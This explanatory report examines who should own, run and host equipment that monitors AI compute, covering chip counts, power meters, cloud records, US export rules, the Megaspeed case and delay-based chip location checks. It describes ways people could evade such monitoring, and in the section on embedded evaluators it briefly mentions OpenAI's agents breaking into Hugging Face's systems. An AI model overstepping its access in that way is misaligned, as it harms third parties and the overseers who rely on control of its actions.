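# Who owns, runs and hosts the equipment that monitors AI computing

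## What is monitored, with what equipment, and what has to be decided about it

Compute monitoring means measuring how much computing power ("compute") an AI data centre uses, and for what, so that an outsider can check whether its users follow a rule. Specialised chips in data centres supply most of this power. The rule might be a limit on the size of training runs (the long computations that produce a new AI model), a duty to test a model before release, or a pledge between rival governments to slow down. Proposals disagree about who should own the measuring equipment and which country it should be in. Some leave the monitoring to the country where the data centre stands, or to the company that runs it. Others give it to the country that supplied the chips, to a rival government with its own devices inside the building, or to a joint or third-party body.

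### Why the chips and not the code

Developers make a model out of data, algorithms and compute. Anyone can copy the data and algorithms at almost no cost and carry them across a border unseen, whereas compute requires heavy, expensive equipment that runs hot. *Verification of Frontier AI*, by the UN's Scientific Advisory Board, a group of independent scientists, gives five reasons for starting with compute: frontier AI cannot do without it, large installations are hard to hide, suppliers can withhold the hardware, engineers can measure its capacity, and very few companies make or own it. By the Board's figures, one manufacturer, TSMC of Taiwan, makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced AI chips. The Board also judges that current techniques for looking inside a finished model, the obvious alternative, cannot reliably prove anything to another party.

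Monitoring of this kind does not cover small users. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper led from the research organisation RAND, considers only activity that occupies thousands of high-end chips for several months.

Counting chips works at that scale because the number of chips and the length of a training run limit how much computation the run can use. The size of a run in FLOP (single arithmetic operations) is the number of chips, times the operations each can perform per second, times the fraction of that speed the run achieves, times its length in seconds. Ten thousand Nvidia H100 chips, each capable of roughly 10^15 operations per second in a number format common in training, would perform about 3 × 10^25 FLOP in ninety days at 40 per cent of full speed. If a verifier (the party that checks) knows only the number of chips and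 the number of days, it can still conclude that the prover (the party under check) got no more than about 8 × 10^25 FLOP out of that hall in that format, which is the total at full speed.

A ceiling on FLOP is weaker than a ceiling on what a model can do, though. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that wants governments to halt frontier AI development, concedes in its *Summary* of a 2024 paper by Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart that training compute is an imperfect proxy for capability. Better algorithms get more capability out of the same number of operations, and a developer who wants to cheat can spread one run over many small sites. Most chips that train models can also run finished ones for customers, which the field calls inference. A verifier therefore needs some idea of what the chips are doing, as well as how many there are.

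### Where the compute stands

Most AI compute is in the United States. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), a study for the Carnegie Endowment, puts almost three-quarters of the world's advanced AI clusters there as of May 2025, and less than 5 per cent of high-performance AI compute in the European Union. In October 2026 the research group Epoch AI calculated, using customs records, that 72 per cent of AI compute since 2022 had ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, including the chips China makes itself (*Geopolitics of AI*).

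The Chinese share is the less certain of the two. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought chips with the combined computing power of 290,000 to 1.6 million Nvidia H100s into China through 2025. The median estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of all the compute in the country.

About 18 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity is outside the United States and China. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives a world total of 17.1 million H100-equivalents, so that share is very roughly three million, while the threshold of interest is in the thousands. An agreement that covered only sites in the United States and China would therefore leave room elsewhere for a great many large training runs.

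The distribution of AI compute by owner differs from its distribution by location. Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, regardless of where the chips were. Most frontier developers do not own the chips they use, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*.

All these figures go out of date quickly. According to Epoch AI, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, so a verifier who fitted every existing hall with sensors this year would have a bigger job next year.

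### The equipment

Baker and colleagues describe six layers of checks. Whistleblowers, interviews with staff and national intelligence make up three of them and need no device in the data centre. The other three rely on hardware, and to these one can add the plainer tools of inspection. In rising order of difficulty, more or less:

- Operator logs. The operator, meaning the company or agency that runs the data centre, can keep records of which job ran on which chips. It can also hand over a commitment, a short cryptographic fingerprint that fixes the contents of a record without revealing them, and open the record itself at a later audit.
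- Cameras and seals. Inspectors count the chips once, then leave cameras running and put tamper-evident seals on the racks, so that nobody can move or open one unnoticed.
- Analog sensors, which record a physical quantity such as power draw or temperature. Analysts infer chip use from the readings.
- Network taps, which copy or fingerprint the data passing along the cables between chips. Large training runs need very heavy traffic there.
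- Security features inside the chips themselves. A chip can keep a protected log of its own activity, or send a signed reply to a distant server, whose delay gives a rough idea of where on Earth the chip is (location verification).
- Computers to analyse the readings. If neither side trusts the other's machines, they can use a trusted cluster, a small set of computers that both have secured, to compare the evidence with what the prover declared, partly by running samples of the declared work again.

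A power meter is a crude device, but it can help check how many chips a data centre is running. According to figures given by Phillips-Robins and colleagues, the Stargate data centre in Abilene, Texas, which serves OpenAI, was running an estimated 100,000 Nvidia GB200 chips on more than 200 megawatts by December 2025, or about two kilowatts a chip. If the operator had declared only 20,000 chips, a meter on the supply line would have exposed the gap within minutes. The meter could not show whether the chips were training a forbidden model or answering customers' questions. The UN Scientific Advisory Board notes that retrofitted power meters and bandwidth monitors give no direct evidence about what happens inside a computation. MIRI suggests that verifiers could use sample workloads to learn which patterns of power and traffic go with innocent use, but it also thinks it would be hard to make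 such methods robust against someone trying to fool them.

Little of the more sophisticated monitoring equipment is ready. Baker and colleagues found a plausible answer to every implementation problem they identified, but they expect that a determined state could get around both the on-chip and the off-chip layers until research makes substantial progress. Their early paper, which had not been peer reviewed, draws on 18 expert interviews. The UN Scientific Advisory Board collected expert views on hardware-based checks between states, which ranged from feasible in two years for tens of millions of dollars to impossible. According to MIRI, on-chip location checks are vulnerable because today's chips lack protection against a well-resourced attacker who extracts the secret key and fakes the reply.

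Inspections and camera monitoring, by contrast, could start almost at once with existing technology, but both need access to the data centre. The methods available today therefore require the most cooperation from the host, the state where the data centre is located.

None of this equipment finds undeclared data centres. States look for those with satellites and other intelligence tools that don't need permission from the state being observed. Arms controllers call these tools national technical means.

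### Four decisions

Four things have to be decided about any monitoring device, and different parties can decide them, so there may be no single answer to whose monitoring it is.

The owner of a monitoring device chooses its parts and supplier, and has the best claim to open it for inspection. The operator calibrates the sensor, installs software updates and can switch the device off. The state where the device is located can expel the technicians or cut the cable, regardless of the contract. Whoever stores and analyses the readings can check them at their own pace and may learn trade secrets from them. A copy kept abroad survives even if the host state later closes the site.

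The US Commerce Department might own a power meter at a data centre in Abu Dhabi. Emirati technicians might maintain it, and its readings might go to a server in Virginia. The ownership and the data would be American, but the meter's location and maintenance, which matter most in a dispute, would be Emirati. With chips that have built-in security features, a data centre company owns the chip outright, but the manufacturer may still write the low-level software and hold the keys that make the chip's reports credible.

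### Three clusters

How the four decisions fall depends on who the parties are, and host, operator and prover can be three different ones.

The simplest case is a US company's cluster in the United States, such as the one at New Carlisle, Indiana. Even there, two companies are involved, since Amazon runs the machines and Anthropic uses them for its model. The US government is the verifier under a domestic law, but under a treaty it would be the prover, answerable to a foreign state for what both companies do.

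In the second case, a US company operates a cluster in Abu Dhabi for a customer that might be an American or an Emirati developer. The United Arab Emirates has power over the data centre because it is on Emirati land, and the United States does because it can regulate the company and the export of the chips. More such sites seem likely. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a data centre takes about 22 months from approval to running chips in the Emirates, compared with 24 in the United States, not counting any delay from the war in Iran.

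In the third case, a Chinese company rents American-designed chips in Malaysia from a local or foreign data centre firm. The host, the operator and the prover can come from three countries, and the chip supplier from a fourth. In the spring of 2026 Epoch AI still described this kind of renting as generally permitted under US export controls, subject to screening of the customer and the use. On 16 November the US Commerce Department tightened the rules, including for overseas data centres where Chinese entities can rent computing power, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. The case still matters even if the renting shrinks, because someone has to find out whether it has. A location check would not help, because every chip would be in Malaysia, as documented. The UN Scientific Advisory Board lists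 renting abroad as a workaround for this reason.

| | US company's cluster in the US | US-operated cluster in Abu Dhabi | Chinese company renting in Malaysia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who owns the device | The data centre company, the US government or, under a treaty, a foreign verifier | The US operator, or either government | The data centre firm, the Malaysian government or a US agency |
| Who operates it | Company staff, a US agency or visiting inspectors | The operator's staff, or technicians from either government | The firm's staff, a Malaysian regulator or, for on-chip features, the chip maker from a distance |
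| Whose soil it stands on | United States | United Arab Emirates | Malaysia |
| Where the readings go | A US server, or a site that a foreign verifier accepts | Abu Dhabi, the United States or both | Malaysia, the United States or a third country |

Only the soil has a single entry in each column. Everything else is negotiable, but hardly any negotiation is happening now.

### No treaty in force

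As of early December 2026, no treaty on monitoring compute is in force. On 23 November, at a summit on AI safety in Barbados, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked governments to develop a multilateral framework for AI risks, with independent oversight, within a year, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). The summit did not aim to produce a treaty or binding rules, according to *Omenirea trebuie să păstreze controlul asupra propriei lumi*, a report by the Romanian news agency Mediafax.

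The agreements that governments did reach that month concern other things. The United States and nine partners signed a declaration on AI supply chains and promised to act together against theft and smuggling, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026). The same report describes a planned US-Chinese channel for warnings about AI incidents as not yet operational. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that President Trump opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology. The UN General Assembly is due to hold an informal plenary on responsible AI on 15 December to build political support for a Global Dialogue on AI Governance in May 2027, according to Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?*.

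Without a treaty, a foreign government has no general right to install a meter in someone else's data centre. The operator can install one in its own building, the host country can require one by law, and the country that supplies the chips can make one a condition of sale.

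## The case for monitoring owned and run by the host country or data centre operator

A data centre operator can monitor its own site without a treaty, and it usually has most of the equipment already. Cloud companies record who rents which chips, and for how long, so they can bill customers. They also track power draw and network traffic to catch faults early. A government that wants to monitor compute on its own soil can start by asking for these records.

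When the host country runs the monitoring, trade secrets also go no further than a domestic regulator, and no foreign device enters the data centre, where it might record more than it should. A national regulator can demand records by law and fine a company that withholds them, which a visiting inspector could not do. Foreign inspection has met resistance before. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, a proposal for AI institutions modelled on the nuclear ones, recalls that Soviet objections to on-site inspection held up arms control during the Cold War. In the 1990s the American pharmaceutical industry lobbied against inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention, for fear of losing trade secrets.

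### What a cloud provider can see

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) examines how much a regulator could learn from a provider's records. Its model is banking, where governments already require private firms to identify customers, keep records and report suspicious payments. The table gives the paper's assessment of each kind of record, based partly on interviews with providers.

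| Record | Does the provider have it? | What it reveals | Can a customer disguise it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name, billing address, payment card, IP address | Yes | Who is renting | Yes, much of it |
| Chips rented and hours used | Yes | The most computation the customer can have done | Hardly at all |
| Power draw, traffic between machines | Yes | Roughly how much computation, and of what kind | Partly, probably at a cost in speed |
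| How busy each chip and its memory are | Some providers do | The same, more precisely | Partly, probably at a cost in speed |
| Code, training data, settings | No | Which model, and what it learned from | The provider cannot normally look |

The billing records show how many chips a customer used and for how long, which is enough to calculate the most computing its training run could have used. The customer can't falsify these figures without falsifying its own order. Heim and colleagues call this kind of estimate compute accounting.

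If each provider counts only the computing it supplies, a developer can avoid a reporting threshold by splitting a training run between several providers. Suppose the law requires a report on any run above 10^26 FLOP, and a developer rents 30,000 H100s for thirty days from each of four providers in turn, moving the partly trained model each time. At 40 per cent of full speed, it gets about 3 × 10^25 FLOP from each provider and more than 1.2 × 10^26 in total. Even at full speed, it could not reach the threshold with any one of them. Heim and colleagues therefore want providers to record the rate of computation as well as the total. A customer computing at the rate in this example would pass the threshold in a little over three months, which gives the provider enough reason to ask what the customer is doing.

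The provider needs readings from the machines to tell training from inference. In a large training run, tens of thousands of chips work at a fairly constant load, exchange data in regular patterns and have little traffic with the internet. Software can learn to recognise these characteristics. Heim and colleagues describe one set of experiments in which classifiers, using readings from over 3,000 jobs on a cluster at MIT, distinguished AI jobs across ten model designs with 95 per cent accuracy.

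Heim and colleagues doubt that this figure would hold up in a commercial data centre. Researchers mostly ran the jobs themselves, on only a few hardware set-ups. Even a 5 per cent error rate may be too high when a mistake means reporting an innocent customer to the government. A customer with something to hide would make the task even harder, much as money launderers break a large payment into small ones.

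The provider can tell that a training run took place and roughly how large it was, but it can't see the content, such as whether the training data included biological sequences or whether the developer ran the safety test it promised. Cloud companies deliberately prevent their own staff from seeing customers' code and data, and few customers would stay if they didn't. Confidential computing might offer a way around this, by using a protected area of the chip to let a customer prove a single statement about a job without disclosing the rest. Nvidia's H100 has such an area, but in 2024 nobody had fully validated the technique for checking training runs.

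Heim and colleagues would give the provider three jobs in monitoring, besides keeping the models secure. As a record-keeper, it stores the readings and hands them over when a regulator has legal grounds to ask. As a verifier, it compares the readings with what the customer declared. If a developer says it is training several small models and the traffic looks like one very large one, the provider reports the mismatch. As an enforcer, it can refuse access to chips until the developer shows that it has notified the government, or stop a job halfway. The provider is better placed to enforce rules than any foreign sensor, because a network tap can only record a forbidden run, not stop it.

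### When operator and developer are partners

At the frontier, the provider often has a stake in what its customer is doing, contrary to what the arguments above assume. Google builds data centres for its own models, and Heim and colleagues point to the financial ties between OpenAI and Microsoft and between Anthropic and Amazon. They write that both companies in such a pair gain from fast progress and have unusually strong incentives to collude on false reports.

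Their remedies come from outside the pair. Government inspectors could make spot checks, whistleblowers could have a protected channel, and operators could need a revocable licence. A registry of chip sales would show whether an operator had declared all its hardware. Belfield also describes a check in which an auditor sends cryptographic challenges to randomly chosen chips. A chip that fails to answer in time may be busy with an undeclared run, and the auditor learns nothing about the computation itself. These remedies are plausible where a government is willing to punish the companies involved, but they require much more than reading the operator's bills.

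### What the law requires now

The United States once came close to the scheme that Heim and colleagues describe. In 2023, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 required companies to report any cluster capable of more than 10^20 operations per second, about 100,000 H100s. Draft rules that followed would have required cloud providers to identify foreign customers and report those customers' largest training runs. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

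The European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models since August 2026. A developer must notify the Commission of any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, and its technical documentation must state the compute and the training time. The Commission can ask for more information, test the model and impose fines. However, the developer supplies the compute figure, and these rules don't require the operator that rented out the chips to confirm it.

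One European environmental rule does apply to data centres themselves. Heim and colleagues note that those with at least 500 kilowatts of installed computing equipment must report their energy use, installed power and data traffic. At the two kilowatts per chip estimated for Abilene, about 250 chips would meet that threshold. The reports would help a regulator find large sites, but because they are yearly, they would hardly ever identify a single training run.

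California's frontier AI law covers developers above a compute threshold of 10^26 FLOP and requires safety frameworks and incident reports from them. The state also provides for a registry of auditors, and Illinois will require audits from 2028. A registry determines who may audit, but an auditor's access to the data centre's logs depends on the scope of the audit. An audit of safety documents alone would not need the logs.

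China gives its regulators more intrusive powers, but they apply in different circumstances. Poe Zhao, a technology analyst interviewed by The Indian Express, says regulators can inspect training data and algorithms, but companies' duties apply when they offer a generative AI service to the public in mainland China. Those duties would not seem to cover a model that a laboratory trains and keeps for its own use. Zhao mentions no powers over compute records. A newer Chinese framework recommends that developers check safety during training, but it is only guidance.

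### Evaluators inside the companies

American companies have volunteered for inspection that no law requires. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, pledged to let outside evaluators work inside the company with much the same access as its staff, and Sam Altman promised the same for OpenAI. Evaluators had usually tested finished models shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests come too late, since some of the worst risks arise while a company is still developing a model or using it internally. It cites as an example the incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

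Anthropic moved first, announcing on 15 October that a team from METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, had started work (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). The team's six members have company hardware, office space and the right to publish without prior approval, subject to limited redactions, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. Other evaluators get less, and those in the lowest of Anthropic's three tiers still need the company's permission to publish, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*.

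METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, examines how far AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could state its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, because it said the evidence could help competitors. This is an awkward precedent for compute monitoring, because Anthropic gives compute as an example of information too commercially sensitive to publish. An embedded evaluator might well see the figures that a foreign government would want, but the government would get only the evaluator's conclusion and have to take it on trust.

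OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who quotes the terms at length in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), welcomes the choice of partners but argues that the terms fall well short of what Altman promised. Apollo Research has six people at OpenAI for four months. It may publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. METR's first assessment covers one training run, OpenAI's largest with reinforcement learning. OpenAI promised to show its assessors model checkpoints, source code, training data and technical documents, among other things. These all concern the models more than the data centres they run in.

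Independence is another difficulty. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that Anthropic pays the consultancy Accenture to evaluate it while the two run a joint business group. OpenAI dismissed three employees over the handling of sensitive information, and two of them believe the real reason was how they communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this, according to Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluation may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on the company's decisions. Ten weeks after the pledges, the evaluators have desks and some published results, but no law requires the companies to keep them.

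### Certifying the regulator

Even thorough domestic monitoring leaves other countries unsure whether to trust it. One solution is for an outside body to examine each country's regulator, while the regulator oversees the data centres. Robert Trager and colleagues proposed such a body in 2023. It would certify whole jurisdictions based on whether they have the agreed rules and whether their regulators enforce them.

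Other industries already work this way. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) cites the Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards against money laundering, and the UN agencies for civil aviation and shipping. All three monitor whether states have adopted good rules and, in some cases, whether states enforce them.

Belfield supplies the incentive. Under his Secure Chips Agreement, modelled on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, member states would export large quantities of advanced chips only to countries with a certified system of regulation. A country that wanted the chips would pass rules on large training runs and have its regulator collect usage reports from operators. It would then submit the system for review. If it failed or later lapsed, shipments would stop until it complied. Belfield thinks the threat would bite because chips go out of date so quickly that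 nobody can live off a stockpile for long. Only a handful of producing countries would have to agree, chiefly the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. (His own agency would go beyond certification and monitor firms and clusters directly, perhaps with its own inspectors.)

The sanction is slow, though, because losing a certificate stops only future chip deliveries. Chips already installed keep running, possibly for long enough to finish the run that caused the trouble. Heim and colleagues raise a different worry about the banking analogy. Most states want to stop terrorist financing, but some may see lax AI rules as a way to attract business, as Ireland did with low corporate taxes. Belfield himself expects importers such as the United Arab Emirates to resent the arrangement, and thinks a club of American allies without China is the more likely outcome.

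Certification also depends on the host's regulator having access to the records, which a foreign operator may hold. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2026) collected public information on 775 data centre projects outside the United States, up to the third quarter of 2024. American companies operated 18 per cent of the projects, but these made up 48 per cent of the total value. Among projects with a reported AI use, the American share was 56 per cent by value. These are rough estimates, because the paper uses investment as a proxy for computing capacity and projects worth 36 per cent of the total had no identifiable operator. Still, a regulator outside the United States would often depend on logs kept by a company that is also subject to the American government, which could impose its own rules on the same data centre.

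### When the state takes its companies' side

Self-monitoring works when the state judges its companies impartially, or at least has its own reasons to catch them breaking the rules. A government that fears an accident at home, or wants to collect a fine, will read the logs with some suspicion. The evidence on whether the United States meets this condition in 2026 is mixed. The Federal Trade Commission has opened an inquiry into the AI laboratories, according to Tom's Guide, but Formosa Deportiva quotes President Trump praising their "tremendous self-policing".

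Under a treaty between rivals, each government has to prove its own compliance, and it may want a training run that breaks the limit to succeed. The operator could then cheat simply by leaving a block of machines out of its logs or recording a training run as customer traffic, and the regulator would approve the result. Cryptographic commitments would not help, because a hash proves only that nobody has altered a record since it was hashed, not that the record was true to begin with. An honest operator could not easily refuse to take part. Heim and colleagues cite China's 2017 intelligence law, which obliges companies to assist the state when directed, and the American surveillance orders that gave the government access to more than 42,000 Microsoft accounts in 2022.

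Defenders of self-monitoring can reply that outsiders can audit the host and compare its declarations with the sellers' records. Audits are of limited help, though, because an auditor appointed by the host will not reassure a rival who distrusts the host, and using an auditor the rival trusts means letting a foreigner back into the building, which the host wanted to avoid.

The sellers' records are the stronger part of the reply. Belfield proposes starting a chip registry with reports from only six companies: Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. Suppose their records show 60,000 H100s in a country whose operators declare 45,000. A foreign government would know to ask about the missing 15,000 without sending inspectors into the country. At 40 per cent of full speed, those chips could perform nearly 5 × 10^25 FLOP in ninety days.

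That works well for a country that buys all its chips abroad through legal channels, such as the Emirates or Malaysia. It works badly for China, which makes some of its own chips and has received many others from smugglers. It would also do little to reassure China about the United States, because five of the six companies are American and China would largely be checking American records against other American records.

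A registry also counts chips without showing what they do. If a government and its companies declare every chip but disguise a forbidden training run as inference for customers, the sales records will match the declarations, and most of the evidence of the run will be in logs they wrote themselves.

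## The case for monitoring by the country that supplies the chips

A country that supplies scarce chips can block their export unless the buyer says where they will be installed and who will use them, and lets someone check. The United States can do this because American companies design most advanced AI chips, and its export rules also cover many chips made abroad with American technology. This approach doesn't require a treaty, because countries that want the chips have to accept the conditions.

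The supplier is also likely to be more suspicious than a host government that wants its own company to succeed. The supplier keeps its leverage after the first sale because, as Belfield argues, buyers could not rely on stockpiled chips for long.

The supplying country can check some conditions before the chips leave. In January, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026), the office of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls, set such conditions for selling certain chips to China. The buyer must show that it has sufficient security procedures, and an independent third party must verify the chips' performance by testing them in the United States, where China cannot obstruct the test. Checking what happens to the chips after delivery is much harder.

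### The rule of November 2026

For several years, Chinese companies that could not buy the best American chips could rent them in neighbouring countries. As the United States tightened its controls, Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became among the largest importers of advanced chips, according to The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026).

The bureau restricted this renting with *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule it released on 16 November that took effect three days later. An exporter now needs a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows that the data centre will provide "a significant volume of computing power" to companies headquartered in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China, Russia or Iran. The same applies to companies whose ultimate parent is headquartered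 in one of those places.

The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). A chip's score is its speed in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. An H100 performs about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so it scores just under 16,000, and about 750 H100s reach the threshold. At 40 per cent of full speed, they would perform about 2.3 × 10^24 FLOP in ninety days, less than a quarter of the amount at which the European Union requires a developer to notify it. Most treaty proposals concern much larger clusters.

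In practice, any foreign data centre that wants the chips has to know who its customers are. The exporter must find out how the data centre checks its customers, and whether anyone in the restricted countries owns or controls one of them, directly or indirectly. If the data centre can't or won't provide this information, the exporter counts as knowing about the forbidden use, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). Failing to answer therefore counts against the buyer, whereas under most forms of inspection the inspector has to prove that something is wrong.

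The duty extends to customers' customers. If a Singaporean firm rents chips and uses them to train a model for a Chinese company, the computing counts as Chinese. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) notes that existing contracts may not give operators the information they need to check this. The rule also covers later changes of use, even if the chips do not move. Data centres that already serve such customers above the threshold have until 17 February 2027 to obtain a licence. Computing for commercial recommender systems, which suggest products or videos, is exempt.

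A separate part of the rule requires a licence for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, whoever the customer is, because the Bureau of Industry and Security sees a higher than normal risk of diversion there. Companies with an American headquarters or parent are exempt if the reports are filed, which Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes as monthly. The bureau also warns that governments that tolerate evasion may face import restrictions or tighter chip licensing.

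This monitoring relies on exporters' records of the data centres' customer checks and requires no sensors. A front company whose real owners stay hidden would pass these checks unless somebody investigated it. A customer could also try to stay under the threshold by renting 700 H100s from each of ten providers. But to train a single model on all 7,000, it would have to connect the sites, and the rule adds together data centres that share workloads. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer find it unclear whether an operator must also add up the computing it sells to separate restricted customers.

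The rule's legal basis may not be secure either. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the bureau used to advise that its rules did not cover renting out computing capacity, because the provider ships nothing to the user. The bureau now maintains that controls dating from 2023 covered some of this renting all along, but Morrison Foerster calls that position contestable.

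A bill in Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would give the bureau explicit authority. The House of Representatives has passed it, according to The Korea Times' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access*, but WilmerHale still described it as proposed on 18 November. If the Senate does not act before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, supporters will have to reintroduce the bill.

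### What inspectors needed in the Megaspeed case

American officials sometimes carry out end-use checks, visiting a foreign buyer to see whether exported goods are where they should be. They visited Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company that supplies computing power to Chinese customers from data centres in Southeast Asia. The American authorities suspect it of diverting Nvidia chips to China. Megaspeed says it cooperated with the inspections, and it has hired an American law firm to count its chips, according to CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026).

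The Commerce Department opened its investigation in 2024 and asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025, according to a joint statement with the Department of Justice (2026). Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in June. That month, agents from the bureau and Singaporean law enforcement officers visited the company and interviewed its chief executive, Alice Huang. The investigators could get Nvidia's records under American law because it is an American company, but they had no police powers in Singapore and needed its cooperation for the visit.

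Singapore had been investigating Megaspeed since February 2025 because its police and customs suspected false declarations about server purchases, which would be an offence under Singaporean law, as the Ministry of Home Affairs explained in *Singapore’s Investigations into Alice Huang (Huang Le) and Megaspeed International Pte Ltd* (2026). The two governments seem to have shared little information. Singapore first learned of American interest in the company from the American visit on 24 June, according to The Straits Times' *Police probe into Alice Huang found insufficient evidence of offences*. Singaporean police questioned Huang the same day and impounded her passport, which the American agents could not have done. In February 2026 the police found insufficient evidence of an offence in the declarations and returned her passport. The investigation of the company continues.

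The companies under investigation had sent their servers on from Singapore to Malaysia, so a visit in Singapore could not establish where the chips were. Finding out whether the servers were still in Malaysia required checking Malaysian customs records or counting machines in Malaysian data centres.

The records had gaps. Malaysia requires no permit to import AI chips, and it has required one to re-export high-performance American AI chips only since July 2025, according to The Business Times' *Malaysia denies clearing Megaspeed, checks for illegal chip re-exports*. Trade ministry officials visit data centres where Megaspeed's Malaysian affiliate, Speedmatrix, is a tenant, but the ministry calls these visits routine and denies that they cleared the company.

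Malaysian data centres also had no duty to disclose their end users. People in the industry estimate that about half of the country's 1.4 gigawatts of capacity serves the Chinese market, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia working with Singapore, US against chip smuggling*. The article also quotes Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim as saying on 13 November 2026, more than sixteen months after the visit in Singapore, that Malaysia had received no formal request from Singapore or the United States. Malaysia's trade minister has since announced that data centres will have to disclose their chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

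The United States did not need anyone's permission to stop chip sales. On 23 November it moved to put Megaspeed and six related companies on its Entity List, which means they need additional licences and will probably not get them. That may prevent new deliveries, but it does not locate the missing chips.

### Locating a chip by the delay in its reply

If chips could report their location, inspectors would need to make fewer visits. The Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025, would require that advanced chips have a location-verification mechanism before they leave the United States. Exporters would have to tell the Commerce Department if they learned that a chip had moved without permission. The Korea Times reports that senators were considering a chip-tracking proposal in mid-November 2026, though it does not name the bill, so a legal duty of this kind had not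 yet been enacted.

The usual design relies on the fact that no message can travel faster than light. It needs a reference server, which is an ordinary computer with a good clock at a known place, and a secret key inside the chip.

1. The manufacturer gives each chip its own secret key and keeps the matching public key, which can check the chip's signature but not forge it.
2. The reference server sends the chip a fresh random number and starts its clock.
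3. The chip signs the number with its secret key and sends it back. Since the number is new each time, nobody can prepare the answer in advance.
4. The server stops the clock and checks the signature against the public key.
5. The server turns the delay into a maximum distance. It repeats the exchange several times and uses the fastest reply, because congestion can slow the others down.

A signal in optical fibre travels about 200 kilometres in a millisecond. It has to go out and come back, so each millisecond of delay allows for at most 100 kilometres of distance. The true distance is usually well below this limit, because cables bend and the chip needs time to sign.

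Suppose that a Malaysian data centre has declared a chip, and the chip answers a server in Singapore in 4 milliseconds. The chip must be within 400 kilometres of Singapore, or within 600 kilometres if the signal travelled by radio, which is about 50% faster than light in fibre. The chip is therefore not in China. The nearest part of Hainan, China's southernmost province, is almost 2,000 kilometres away, and a reply from there over fibre would take at least about 20 milliseconds.

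The same reply does not prove that the chip is in Malaysia, since the circle also includes Singapore and part of Sumatra. A second server in Kuala Lumpur could narrow down the location. If that server got a reply within 1 millisecond, the chip would have to be within 100 kilometres of the city, and therefore in Malaysia.

The host can delay a chip's reply to the server, for example by routing it through a distant city, but can't speed it up. It therefore can't make a chip smuggled into China look as though it is in Johor, which is the deception that matters most to a supplier worried about smuggling, though it can make a chip in Johor look as though it might be in China. A slow reply doesn't prove smuggling, since it may also come from a damaged cable or a host that resents the check, and the supplier has to decide whether to send an inspector or hold back the next shipment. The check also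 works only if nobody has extracted the chip's key and put it in another machine nearer the server.

The check does not show who is using the chip, which is why the November rule asks about customers instead.

### Who runs the reference servers

A reference server can be outside the monitored data centre, and even in another country. The one in the example is in Singapore, outside Malaysian jurisdiction, and could be a rented machine in a commercial data centre. Location checks are therefore less intrusive than any sensor inside the monitored building.

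The arrangement works less well the closer the chips are to a restricted country, because the server is more likely to have to be on the host's own soil, where the host can unplug it. Iran, which is on the list of restricted countries, has a coast only a little over 200 kilometres from Abu Dhabi. To rule out Iran, a server in Abu Dhabi would need a reply within about 2 milliseconds. A server in Riyadh, nearly 800 kilometres away, could not rule it out.

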